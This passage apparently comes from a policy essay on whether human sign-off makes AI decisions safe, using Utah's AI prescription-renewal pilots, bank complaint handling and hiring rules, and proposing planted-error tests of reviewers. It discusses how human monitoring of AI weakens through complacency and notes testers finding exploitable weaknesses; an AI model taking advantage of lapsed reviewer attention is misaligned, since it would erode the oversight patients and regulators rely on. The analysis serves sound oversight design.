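While doctors must approve every prescription, the main evidence about the AI is how often they agree with it. An agreement target is easier to meet when doctors pay less attention. Suppose Nolla's app gets 10 of the first 100 prescriptions wrong. If doctors spot all ten, they agree with the app 90 percent of the time, and the pilot stays at this stage. If they spot only four, they agree 96 percent of the time, and the app goes on to prescribe by itself. Utah could guard against this by having doctors choose a treatment before they see the app's choice, or by adding some deliberately wrong prescriptions to test whether doctors catch them. Using two doctors per patient helps, because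 it shows how often doctors disagree with each other.

Seeing no serious adverse events among 100 patients is weak evidence at this stage. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, and that would be the rate for the app and two doctors together.

Once the app issues prescriptions directly, the state begins to learn what happens when no doctor intervenes. If 500 such patients had no serious events, that would put the rate of such events below about 0.6 percent. The drawback is that a patient might use the wrong cream for a week before a doctor notices. That seems acceptable for acne treatment, but a similar delay with insulin would not be.

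Monthly samples are good for noticing that a system has got worse, but they often miss rare errors. If the app writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong, a 10 percent sample will contain none of them about 59 percent of the time.

Whether Doctronic's results meet a proposed target can depend on how agreement is counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that during the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The first doctor to look agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. The 91 percent figure would miss both Nolla's target and Legion's, while the 97 percent figure would meet Nolla's. The system passed the other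 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of these.

The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The state's newer pilots have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

Human approval also reassured the state, perhaps too much. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged officials to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The state refused, citing human review. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), said that because a doctor reviewed every renewal, the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The reply gives no figure for how many bad renewals doctors catch.

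Doctronic had to analyse the risk in every disagreement between its system and a doctor and send the state monthly reports. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside testers had found potential weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. After about three months, the office knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, when Fierce Healthcare wrote about it, so the state had not loosened the review on a fixed schedule.

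State and federal law technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The companies therefore needed a waiver, and Utah made the testing a condition of the waiver. A company whose AI only drafted renewals for a doctor to sign would probably not have needed one, so it might have avoided the testing. That fits the critics' claim that permanent sign-off attracts less scrutiny, but Utah may also have required the testing because the idea was new and controversial.

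The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that pilots of this kind make human review episodic instead of continuous. Whether patients lose much depends on how attentive a doctor stays after approving a thousand good prescriptions. Utah could test this cheaply by slipping a few deliberately bad prescriptions into those that doctors review, before it lets any system prescribe alone.

### Responsibility for the whole process

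According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, also said in 2026 that checking outputs one by one is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. The executives want financial institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as those institutions would have done before adopting the technology.

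A bank might use AI to draft replies to complaints and propose compensation. The clerk who approves each letter can judge whether £80 is a sensible offer, but she can't see that customers who write in poor English receive £20 less on average for the same complaint. A manager responsible for the whole process can order a comparison of offers across customers and have the system changed if it confirms the problem.

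Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight similarly. One person corrects individual outputs, another studies the system's behaviour over many cases and can have it redesigned, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues judge this oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

Naming a responsible manager does not by itself produce evidence, and her annual statement that the system is under control could become as empty as a clerk's approval. But unlike most clerks, she can commission tests, and company accounts seem to have improved modestly once executives with similar power had to certify them. A regulator could ask which tests she ordered and what she changed as a result, which would make it harder for her to rely on a bare assurance.

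### Keeping reviewers who catch little

The main objection to requiring proof that human review works is that it may remove reviewers who do some good. Suppose an agency's AI makes 1,000 errors a year that would each harm one person, and reviewers catch 15 percent of them without introducing errors of their own. If the agency dismisses the reviewers because 15 percent is a poor score, 150 more people will be harmed each year. A small agency might lose much better reviewers because it couldn't afford to test them.

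Reviewers may also be useful in ways that a catch rate doesn't measure. Gaube and colleagues count taking over when an AI fails as a form of effective oversight, distinct from detecting errors. A hospital doctor who rarely corrects a diagnostic tool is still very useful when the tool stops working. Applicants may also want someone to hear appeals, though an agency could provide this without having that person approve every file.

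Another argument is that human sign-off preserves the habit of human authority. Gaube and colleagues note that people increasingly regard oversight as a critical and "perhaps final" safeguard against the risks of AI. If officials stop making decisions, they may lose the skill to judge them and the expectation that a person can say no. Either could be hard to restore later, when the systems are more capable and the need is greater. This is a serious reason for caution, but routine approval may not preserve the habit. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, so they seem to have grown used to approving them. Seeded errors would at least give reviewers regular practice in refusing.

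Green agrees that removing human oversight is not the answer. Under his proposal, an agency that can't show that its human review works must in most cases leave the decision to people. It may not run the algorithm without reviewers.

For systems already in use, a simpler reply is to keep the reviewers but not let their presence excuse anyone from testing. Suppose a regulator allows at most 2 harmful errors per 100 decisions, and an AI makes 2.2 on its own. If nobody has measured what share of these errors the reviewers catch, the regulator counts it as zero and the developer has to improve the system. If a test with planted errors puts the share between 10 and 20 percent, the regulator can credit the reviewers with 10 percent. Assuming they spoil no correct outputs, this lowers the total to 1.98 and the system passes. The credit would apply only to the kinds of error in the test, so a test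 showing that reviewers notice wrong dates would not count as evidence that the system is aligned.

If only tested review earned credit, a recruiter's role could no longer determine whether a tool needs an audit under laws such as New York City's hiring rules. Firms would also have a reason to measure how often their reviewers catch errors, because only a measured catch rate would count in their favour.

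The drawback is that firms may cut reviewers who earn them no credit. An insurer that must test its algorithm anyway could dismiss the doctors who review its decisions to save their salaries. A regulator that wants people available for appeals or breakdowns would therefore have to require them separately, with enough time and authority to do those jobs.
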